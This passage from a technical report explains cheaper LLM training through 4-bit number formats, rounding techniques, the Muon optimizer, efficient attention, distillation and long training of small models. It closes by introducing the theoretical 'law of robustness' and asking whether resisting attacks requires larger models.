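| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6.00 | not in the block | 6.00 |

Three of the six numbers are now zero, and the other three have the same magnitude. In general, any number smaller than 1/24 of the block's largest becomes zero, because values below 0.25 round to 0 rather than 0.5, and 0.25 ÷ 6 is 1/24.

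Small blocks limit the damage from an outlier, since it only affects the numbers that share its scale. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, compared with 32 for MXFP4, and its scales are also more exact. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, and Nvidia rounds them up so that the largest number in a block never exceeds 6 after scaling. In the example, the scale would rise from 0.1 to 0.125, so the largest number, 0.60, would become 4.8, round to 4 and come back as 0.50. In the worst case, the block can't use the magnitudes 4 and 6 at all.

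NVFP4's scales have a narrower range in return, so the format adds a second, 32-bit scale for each whole tensor (a table of numbers, such as one layer's parameters). Hu (2026) tested the effect of a second scale in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* by rounding simulated attention weights, most of them tiny, over 4,096 tokens. Without the second scale, 99.6% of the block scales rounded to zero, erasing the values in their blocks, but none did with it.

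Outliers are a normal product of training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traced many of them to attention. The network has to produce widely separated scores to give an irrelevant token a weight near zero, and the largest scores grew from about 4 to 10 during training. Many feed-forward networks also produce outliers because they multiply two transformed copies of the same input, so the result can grow with the input's square. The outliers moved among channels (positions in the list of numbers that represents a token) early in training, then settled in a few channels that a developer can find and treat separately. Dong and colleagues added back the rounding error in those channels and kept some sensitive operations in higher precision, which together cut the loss gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

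### Which numbers the software rounds

A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters. Training it takes three large multiplications, which account for the six operations per parameter. The forward pass multiplies the layer's input values, called activations, by its parameters. The backward pass starts with the incoming gradient, which measures how the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. It multiplies this gradient by the parameters to get the gradient for the layer below, and by the activations to get the gradient for the layer's own parameters.

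Nvidia's method rounds both inputs of each of the three multiplications to 4 bits. The chip adds up the products in higher precision and outputs the results in BF16 or 32-bit format. The attention calculation, the normalization steps, the table that turns tokens into numbers and the final layer that turns numbers back into tokens stay in 16 or 32 bits.

The optimizer also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every parameter, along with 32-bit gradients and running averages. Without the master copy, rounding would erase small corrections. Suppose a parameter is 1, the scale is 1 and each training step adds 0.001. The next 4-bit value is 1.5, so rounding after every step would return the parameter to 1 each time. Even BF16 would lose the correction, because its next value above 1 is about 1.008. A 32-bit master copy accumulates the corrections. After slightly more than 250 steps, it passes 1.25, halfway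 between 1 and 1.5, and the 4-bit copy switches to 1.5.

The output of a rounding step stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and an exact calculation would give nearly every parameter a gradient of zero. Training software instead passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the model can learn from it.

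A parameter close to a rounding boundary can still cause trouble. If its master copy moves back and forth between 1.249 and 1.251, the number the network uses jumps between 1 and 1.5. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy at the chip company AMD on an MoE model with 20 billion parameters. Every 200 steps, their software compared how far each rounded parameter and its master copy had travelled. If the rounded parameter had travelled more than four times as far, the software reset the master copy to the rounded value, away from the boundary. The remedy cut the number of extra steps needed to reach a set loss, compared with BF16, from 20% to 5%. AMD left the router unrounded because small errors can change which experts it selects.

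### Keeping the errors from adding up

Nvidia combined four further measures, and removing any of them made a model with 12 billion parameters train worse.

#### Stochastic rounding

Rounding to the nearest value introduces a bias. If a gradient of 0.2 occurs a thousand times, nearest rounding turns it into 0 every time, and a total of 200 is lost. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two neighbouring values, a below and b above, with

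probability of rounding up = (x − a) ÷ (b − a)

Stochastic rounding takes a number x between two representable values, a and b, and rounds it up to b with probability (x − a) ÷ (b − a) and otherwise down to a. The average result is a + (b − a) × (x − a) ÷ (b − a) = x, so the rounding is unbiased. For example, if the nearest representable values are 0 and 0.5, a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which averages 0.2. The total of a thousand such gradients will usually fall within about 8 of the correct 200.

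Stochastic rounding makes each individual result less accurate, however, because it may pick the farther of the two neighbouring values. That is acceptable for gradients, whose effects accumulate over many tokens and steps. Nvidia found that using stochastic rounding on parameters or activations instead made a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge: its loss stopped falling and rose sharply.

#### Random Hadamard transforms

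A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a block by adding and subtracting them in fixed patterns, which spreads an outlier over the whole block. For four numbers, the first output is half their sum, and each of the others is half the sum with two of the signs reversed. The block (6, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1) becomes (3.0, 2.7, 3.2, 3.1), so its largest number falls from 6 to 3.2.

The transform doesn't change the result of a multiplication if the software applies it to both inputs. For example, multiplying the original block entry by entry with a second block, (0.1, 2, 1, −1), and adding the products gives 0.6. The second block transforms to (1.05, 0.05, 1.05, −1.95), and the same calculation with the two transformed blocks gives 3.15 + 0.135 + 3.36 − 6.045 = 0.6.

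In some blocks, the transform creates an outlier where there was none. For example, it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). The software therefore flips some signs at random beforehand, so that a regular pattern in the data is unlikely to line up with the transform.

Mixing also gives every output some rounding error from the outlier, so the transform is worth using only where its benefit outweighs this error. Nvidia used it, in blocks of 16, only for the multiplication that produces the parameters' gradients. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, using it in either of the other two multiplications raised the loss.

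#### Consistent rounding of parameters

The forward pass reads the table of parameters by rows, while the backward pass reads it by columns. If the blocks that share a scale follow the direction of reading, the same parameter falls in a different block in each pass and may round to two different values. The gradient is then computed for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of parameters one scale, which works in both directions but is coarser.

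#### Higher precision for sensitive layers

Training diverged when Nvidia rounded every linear layer to 4 bits. The last few layers were the most sensitive, which fits Dong and colleagues' finding that outliers build up towards the end of the network. For its main run, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end. This was cautious, since keeping fewer layers in BF16 also worked in a shorter test.

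### How close 4-bit training comes

Training in FP8 is easier than training in 4-bit formats. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared FP8 with BF16 by continuing the pretraining of a finished 1.5-billion-parameter model for 160 billion tokens in each format. The two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. DeepSeek had already trained a very large model, DeepSeek-V3, mostly in FP8 from the start.

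For the longest test of 4-bit training in its report, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The model is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which take less compute and keep a running summary of the text. The NVFP4 version's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 version's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% in the last fifth of training, when Nvidia gradually reduced the size of each correction to the model's weights.

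The two models' scores on tests of ability were close:

| Tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Commonsense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Programming, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

Nvidia suspects that the lower programming score is noise, and later evidence makes that plausible. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training three times on each of two other models. Programming scores varied by 5.6% of their value on one model and 6.8% on the other, both more than the 4.8% drop in Nvidia's run.

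The gap in loss is more reliable than the small differences in scores. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering loss by 1.5% takes about a third more compute. Nvidia measured a similar effect when it compared the two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 1 trillion tokens, loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

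A developer can close most of the gap in loss by switching to higher precision near the end of training. When Nvidia switched the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, its loss matched the FP8 version's. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and used higher precision for only about 6% of the whole run's computation.

#### Failures that short trials miss

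Agrusa and colleagues compared several published recipes for NVFP4 under the same conditions. They trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model and an MoE model with about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, each for up to 1 trillion tokens. Their best recipe, Mosaic, keeps the last 15% of the network in BF16 and changes Nvidia's method in several ways:

- It scales parameters in rows and rounds them again for the backward pass, instead of using squares.
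- It applies Hadamard transforms to both backward multiplications, in larger blocks of 128.
- It replaces stochastic rounding with an unbiased method that has a smaller error, based on random mixing and a correction to each block's scale.
- For activations and parameters, it chooses for each block whether the largest number should map to 6 or to 4. A number three quarters as large as the maximum lands on 4.5 in the first case, which the format can't hold, and exactly on 3 in the second.

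With Mosaic, the dense model ended training less than 1.2% worse than with BF16, and the MoE model less than 0.81% worse. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's recipe, while repeated runs differed by at most 0.06%. The two models also had different training data and settings, so the MoE model's smaller gap doesn't show that rounding affects MoE models less.

The most useful finding is that a short trial can't show that a recipe is safe for a long run, though it can reveal an immediate failure. When Agrusa and colleagues rounded every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, training went normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Earlier work had trained small models this way for shorter periods without trouble. The ranking of the recipes also didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and some weaker recipes looked better at first.

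This limits what can be concluded from the most ambitious attempt, *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which extended 4-bit numbers to the optimizer's running averages and parts of attention. No layer stayed entirely in BF16, though some sensitive attention products and a small correction to each linear layer did. The 3-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.286, against 2.267 in BF16, a gap of 0.838%, and its average accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower than in BF16. But it trained on only 64 billion tokens, far fewer than the 300 billion after which the larger model in Agrusa and colleagues' study failed.

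The table orders the 4-bit runs by length. The gaps aren't strictly comparable, since some are in training loss and others in loss on held-out text.

| Study | Model | Tokens | Format | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12 billion, hybrid | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion, dense hybrid | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% |
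| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, MoE hybrid | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Ding and colleagues | 3 billion, dense | 64 billion | NVFP4 | BF16 | 0.838% |
| Dong and colleagues | 1.3 billion, dense | 60 billion | NVFP4 | BF16 | 0.58% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 20 billion, MoE | 2 billion | MXFP4 | BF16 | 0.2% |

All of these studies measured loss, and most also measured ability. None measured refusal, and most of the models had no safety training that rounding could have damaged. Loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could stay almost the same even if a model's responses to a few harmful requests changed.

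### How much time it saves

A chip that multiplies four times as fast speeds up training by less than four times, because multiplication is only part of the work. If the rounded multiplications take 70% of the training time, making them four times as fast reduces the total to 30% + 17.5% = 47.5% of the original, a speedup of about 2.1 times. Finding the scales, rounding the numbers and mixing the blocks add time, which makes the actual speedup smaller.

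Wang, Cai and colleagues measured training steps that were 7–22% shorter in FP8 than in BF16, although FP8's peak speed is twice as high. With a 7-billion-parameter model and passages of about 8,000 tokens, the backward pass fell from 5.32 to 3.23 seconds, but the forward pass rose from 1.76 to 2.30 seconds, so the whole step fell from 7.08 to 5.53 seconds. Peak memory fell by only 5–14%, even though FP8 numbers use half as many bits.

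Speed measurements for 4-bit training are scarcer. Nvidia's report focuses on accuracy and gives only peak speeds. AMD simulated its 4-bit arithmetic on chips that were computing in higher precision, which reproduces the rounding errors but saves no time. Ding and colleagues also simulated their 3-billion-parameter run, but they separately timed four layers of a model on one RTX 5090, a consumer chip with real 4-bit circuits. With the common optimizer AdamW, Nvidia's NVFP4 software was 2.0 times as fast as BF16 for the smaller layers and 2.3 times as fast for the larger ones. Ding and colleagues' method was about as fast as Nvidia's software.

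These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers used a single chip, so no time was lost waiting for others, and they turned off stochastic rounding because the chip can't do it efficiently. They also estimated that their 3-billion-parameter model would need 7.8% more tokens to match the loss of BF16, which would slightly reduce the saving.

Nvidia's software used slightly more memory than BF16 did in this test, because it kept the precise copies as well as the rounded ones. Ding and colleagues used 38–42% less, mainly by also storing the optimizer's running averages in 4 bits.

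Attention is harder to speed up because it converts scores into weights between its two large multiplications, and faster multiplication doesn't speed up that step. Hu found that low-precision attention made a full training update of an 8-billion-parameter model at most 1.14 times as fast. Every training run diverged when Hu also used MXFP4 for the attention weights and the values they multiply, so the versions that trained successfully kept both in FP8.

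### Three different uses of low precision

Everything so far concerns low-precision pretraining, in which the chip does the main multiplications in 8 or 4 bits to make training cheaper. Developers also use low precision to make a finished model smaller and faster to run, which they can do in two ways.

Post-training quantization rounds the parameters of a finished model, with no further training. It needs little computing, and anyone who has the parameters can do it. But the model was not trained with rounded numbers, and rounding alone determines each parameter's final value.

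Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to rounding before training ends. The software rounds the parameters in the forward pass, so the loss reflects the rounding, and applies the corrections to the precise master copy. Suppose a parameter is 0.22 and the scale is 0.1, so it rounds to 0.20. If 0.30 would give a lower loss, training can move the master copy up until it passes 0.25 and rounds to 0.30. Post-training quantization would leave it at 0.20. The multiplications usually still run in 8 or 16 bits, so this kind of training is no cheaper than usual.

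DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both use quantization-aware training late in the process. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it begins during post-training and uses MXFP4 for the experts' parameters, which take up much of the memory, and for part of the attention mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens. The software rounds the 32-bit master copy of each expert to 4 bits, then converts the result to FP8 for the multiplication. This conversion loses no information because FP8 has two more exponent bits than the 4-bit format, so it can cover the differences between neighbouring blocks' scales as long as those differences aren't too large. DeepSeek checked that its parameters met this condition, so it could keep its existing FP8 training software.

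According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI applies quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning (training on sample conversations) onward, with parameters in MXFP4 and activations in MXFP8. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a similar method that rounds only the routed experts and leaves everything else in BF16.

The one saving during training comes in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many answers and then learns from their scores. Writing the answers takes most of the computing, and DeepSeek does this with real 4-bit parameters, which is faster and uses less memory. The trainer rounds in the same way, which reduces the mismatch between the program that writes the answers and the one that learns from them.

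The three uses therefore need separate tests. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model went through nearly all of its pretraining in 4 bits, but Nvidia measured its abilities in BF16. Kimi K3 had 4-bit parameters throughout the training that shaped its behaviour, including any safety training in those stages. Rounding a model after release changes the parameters it learned in higher precision, including those its refusals depend on.

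## What else makes training cheaper?

A better optimizer reduces the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given loss. Developers also save money with more efficient attention, distillation and small models trained for a long time, but not always on training. More efficient attention saves most when people use the model, distillation needs a teacher model that somebody has already paid for, and training a small model for longer takes more training compute.

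### How Muon evens out an update

A linear layer's parameters form a table, or matrix. AdamW, the standard optimizer, updates each parameter separately, in proportion to a running average of its gradient divided by the typical size of its recent gradients. Muon updates the matrix as a whole. It adds up recent gradients in a momentum matrix, M, giving older gradients less weight, and then orthogonalizes M.

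Any matrix M has a singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much M stretches each input direction. Orthogonalizing M means replacing every singular value with 1, which gives O = UVᵀ.

For example, a momentum matrix M with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1), so its singular values are 10 and 1. A step proportional to M would change the layer's response to the first input ten times as much as its response to the second. Muon's O has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes both responses equally. After a series of identical gradients, AdamW would move all four parameters by the same amount. Its update, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), turns the first input into (2, 2) and the second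 into (0, 0), so the layer's response to the second input wouldn't change.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, looked for this effect in two MoE models that Moonshot AI had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, one with each optimizer. Muon spread the singular values more evenly in over 90% of the matrices. The difference was largest in the routers, which suggests that MoE models may benefit more from Muon than dense models do.

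An exact decomposition of every matrix at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates O with matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats this calculation, usually five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round replaces every singular value σ with 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. In the example, the two values start at 0.995 and 0.100. They become 0.705 and 0.338 after one round, 1.109 and 0.989 after two, and 0.702 and 0.709 after five. They don't settle at 1, but they only need to be nearly equal. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version with eight such rounds, followed by two with different coefficients that bring the values almost exactly to 1.

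Muon's early advantage faded when Moonshot AI trained larger models on more tokens. Liu and colleagues restored it by changing the update to

W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

where W is the parameter matrix, A and B are its numbers of rows and columns, and η is the step size. The term λW shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it, some parameters grew too large for BF16 to hold accurately. The square root keeps the average change the same for matrices of different shapes, and the 0.2 matches it to AdamW's, so a developer can reuse settings tuned for AdamW.

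### How MuonClip keeps attention values in range

Attention multiplies the current token's list of numbers by one parameter matrix to get a query, q, and multiplies each earlier token's list by another matrix to get a key, k. The score for a pair of tokens is q · k ÷ √d, where q and k each have d entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. If one token's score is 20 higher than another's, its weight is about 500 million times as large.

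When Moonshot AI trained a test model with 53 billion total parameters using plain Muon, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000, which usually makes training unstable. AdamW caused the problem less often.

*Kimi K2* describes the remedy, MuonClip, which adds a step called QK-Clip to Muon. After each update, the software checks the largest score S in each attention head (one of several copies of attention that run in parallel in a layer). If S is above 100, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100 ÷ S) each. With S = 400, this halves both matrices, so the same two tokens would score 100. Because K2's heads share one part of the key, the software leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by 100 ÷ S.

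During K2's training, the largest attention score rose quickly to the cap of 100, then fell below it on its own after about 30% of the steps. The clip let K2 avoid jumps in the loss. DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon but doesn't need the clip, because it rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. K2 couldn't do this because its attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use.

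### How much compute Muon saves

Liu and colleagues trained dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves of loss against compute for two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. AdamW's curve was slightly steeper, with an exponent of −0.054 against Muon's −0.052, so if both curves continued, Muon would need about 57% of AdamW's compute at ten times the budget.

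Independent researchers found smaller savings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from up to 1.4 times for the smallest models (a saving of up to 29%) to 1.1 times for the largest (9%). Wen and colleagues blame many of the higher claims on badly tuned baselines. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled the speed of training. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW.

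Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the advantage does not have to shrink. They adjusted the step size and the λ term to the width of each model and found a speedup of about 1.4 times at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the speedup quickly disappeared as the models grew. They also note that loss falls so slowly with compute that a small tuning mistake can decide the result of the comparison.

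For models of around a billion parameters, the evidence therefore supports a saving of 10–30% over well-tuned AdamW more strongly than a saving of half. Kimi K2 took nearly 9,000 times as much compute as the largest model in Liu and colleagues' scaling study, so its saving could be quite different.

In the largest comparison, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026) trained an MoE model with 30 billion total parameters on 3 trillion tokens. With equal batch sizes, Muon reached a lower loss and scored 82.5 in mathematics against AdamW's 79.7, but the two tied in programming. Muon's main advantage was with larger batches. It still trained well on batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let more chips work at once, so a run finishes sooner, but they do not reduce the number of operations.

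Muon's extra multiplications slow training noticeably only for very small models. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models with 18 and 34 million parameters. Muon did better given the same data, but AdamW did better given the same training time, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time. When Nvidia timed the training of Kimi K2 on 256 chips, the model's own arithmetic ran only about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW. *DMuon* (2026) also reports average step times within 2% of AdamW's. Muon uses less memory too, because it keeps one running value per parameter and AdamW keeps two. Muon may be a disadvantage later, because models tend to do worse when fine-tuned with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*).

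### Cheaper attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons per head and a text of 2,000 tokens needs about 2 million, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

The formula for training compute leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens. Khona and colleagues trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and attention 4,096 numbers wide. In the forward pass of a model this shape, the parameters take 16 billion operations per token, and attention adds about 4 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 524,000 for each earlier token, half for the scores and half for combining the results. Attention takes as much compute as everything else once about 30,000 tokens come before the current one, and 33 times as much after a million. In a training text of 8,192 tokens, a token has about 4,096 others before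 it on average, and attention adds only 13%.

A model in use stores the keys of all earlier tokens, along with the values that attention combines, in a cache that grows with the text, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

DeepSeek-V4 shortens the list of things to compare. It alternates between two kinds of attention layer:

- Compressed Sparse Attention merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, using learned weights. A cheap scoring step in 4-bit arithmetic picks the most relevant merged entries, and the main attention calculation reads only those.
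- Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries. The work still grows with the square of the length, but it is 128 times smaller.

Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek-V3.2 already read only selected tokens. Part of the memory saving comes from storing most of the cache in FP8. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a second version of the sparse method in all but the first two of its 40 layers.

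Kimi K3 drops the growing cache altogether in three of every four attention layers. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Each head keeps a single matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would fill the same space after 64 tokens.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with the same kind of attention, explains how the matrix changes. Old contents fade with each new token, at a separate rate for each row. The layer then looks up the new token's key in the matrix, subtracts the result from the token's actual value and writes in the difference. If the matrix returns (3, 1) and the new value is (5, 1), the layer adds only (2, 0), and the next lookup with that key returns (5, 1). Adding the whole new value, as older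 forms of linear attention do, would make the lookup return (8, 2).

Each token takes the same amount of work however long the text is, so the total grows in proportion to the length. But a matrix of fixed size can't hold a long text exactly. K3 keeps full attention in the remaining quarter of these layers, where the work still grows with the square of the length. For very long texts, the mixture therefore cuts the work of attention to about a quarter at best.

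Most of this saving comes when the model is used, rather than during training. DeepSeek's figures of 27% and 10% are for generating one more token after a million others. Training benefits only to the extent that the training texts are long, and *Kimi K3* describes a run that started with texts of about 8,000 tokens and reached a million in the last of four stages. In the 8-billion-parameter example, removing all the comparison work for texts of 8,192 tokens would save about 12% of training compute.

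A design that makes a model cheaper to run can make its training less efficient. Moonshot AI gave K2 64 attention heads per layer, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. In smaller tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by 0.5–1.2% for the same number of training tokens. But at a sequence length of 128,000 tokens, doubling the heads would have increased the computation needed to run K2 by 83%, so the company accepted the slightly higher loss.

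### Learning from a teacher's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger or more specialised. The simplest method is to have the teacher generate text and train the student to predict it, as in ordinary training. This works with any teacher the developer can query, including one available only through a paid service.

The other way is to train the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The teacher's text contains only one of these tokens, so the student needs many similar examples to learn the proportions. Training on all three probabilities gives it the same information from one position. This method requires access to the teacher's full output probabilities, and the two models normally have to share a vocabulary.

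*DeepSeek-V4* uses the second way in post-training. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. A single student then writes its own answers, and training brings its probabilities closer to the specialists' by reducing the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ q ln(q ÷ p)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the student gives the three tokens 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is 0.092. It would be zero if the two models agreed. Because each term is weighted by q, the penalty is largest for tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher gives a probability near zero. The student writes the answers, so it also gets corrections for its own mistakes, which might never occur in the teacher's text. Kimi K3's post-training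 combines nine specialists in a similar way.

The savings from distillation have to come from the student learning more per token and from reusing the teacher's text for many students, because distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed for each training token. The student still needs six operations per parameter for each token, and the teacher needs two per active parameter to produce it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, that is 98 billion operations per token for the teacher and 18 billion for the student.

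A model can learn more from the same number of passes over a text if the text is reworded each time. In an experiment reported in *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI continued training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text. The model answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten versions reworded by a language model. This is a weak form of distillation, because the rewording model only restated facts that were already in the text. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for rewording and doesn't show how much compute it would take to reach the same score with the original text. The higher score also doesn't show whether a student model learns to refuse the requests its teacher refuses.

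### Small models trained past the optimum

For a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Wen and colleagues use the common rule that a dense model reaches the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers train far beyond this point, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Using a model takes only the forward pass, or two operations per active parameter per token, so

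total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens in use

In a hypothetical example, a model with 5 billion parameters needs 2.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss as a model with 10 billion parameters trained at the optimum.

| | 10 billion parameters | 5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 200 billion | 500 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²² |
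| Compute per token in use (FLOP) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total after 5 trillion tokens in use (FLOP) | 11.2 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²² |

The smaller model is trained for longer and takes 25% more compute to train. It makes up the difference after processing 300 billion tokens in use, and after 5 trillion its total compute for training and use is 42% lower.

Real models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. Liu and colleagues list Qwen2.5-3B, a small dense model from Alibaba, with 2.77 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. That is about 6,500 tokens per parameter and 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. By the rule, the larger model would reach a lower loss, but running it would take 18 times as much compute per token.

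Training for this long can change which other methods work best. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon was the best optimizer at low ratios of tokens to parameters, but two related optimizers did better at eight times the optimal ratio. Very long pretraining may also make a model harder to fine-tune.

### Why Kimi K3's gain has no single cause

Moonshot AI reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* defines scaling efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of compute. By that definition, K3's design would need about 40% as much compute as K2's to reach the same level. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found, a gain of that size lowers the loss by about 4.5% at equal compute.

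Besides the sparser experts, new attention and better data, *Kimi K3* credits a revised training recipe and Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out that Attention Residuals, unlike the other replaced components, don't reduce the compute the model needs. They count towards the 2.5 because they lower the loss.

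Gains like these roughly multiply, so we can't tell from the total how much each change contributed. Four gains of 1.26 times each give about 2.5 times overall, and so do one gain of 1.9 times and three of 1.1 times. The extra sparsity probably contributed little by itself. The scaling law in *Kimi K2* predicts that going from a sparsity of 48 to 56 saves only about 5% of the compute, though K3 also changed the design of its experts.

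The changes can also depend on each other. If Muon helps routers most, for example, a new version of Muon may help more in a model with more experts. Moonshot AI could measure each change's contribution by training a version of K3 without it, but the separate results still might not multiply to 2.5. The 2.5 figure also excludes savings from what K2 and K3 have in common, including most of the saving from Muon and from a mixture of experts, since K2 already used both.

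## Does robustness itself have to be paid for in model size or compute?

A cheaply trained model could be fragile, however careful its developer was about safety, if resisting attacks requires more parameters or compute than the developer used. The best theoretical reason to expect this is a theorem about how large a network must be to fit noisy data smoothly. However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to refusal in language models, and in experiments larger models resist some attacks much better than smaller models do, but others hardly any better.

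### The law of robustness

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. If it is 1,000, the same move could change the output by as much as 10. An attacker who can make only small changes to the input therefore can't change the output much when the constant is small.

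Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant for models that fit noisy data. Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input of d numbers and a label between −1 and 1. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The model has p parameters of limited size, and a slight change in them changes its outputs only slightly.
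- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
- The labels contain noise, a part with variance σ² that nobody could predict from the input.
- The model fits the training data below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε. It has therefore memorised some of the noise.

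With high probability, every such model then satisfies

Lipschitz constant ≥ c × (ε ÷ σ) × √(nd ÷ p)

where c stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, the square root is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and falls to 1 only at a million.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant, so it can't often be close to both values. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

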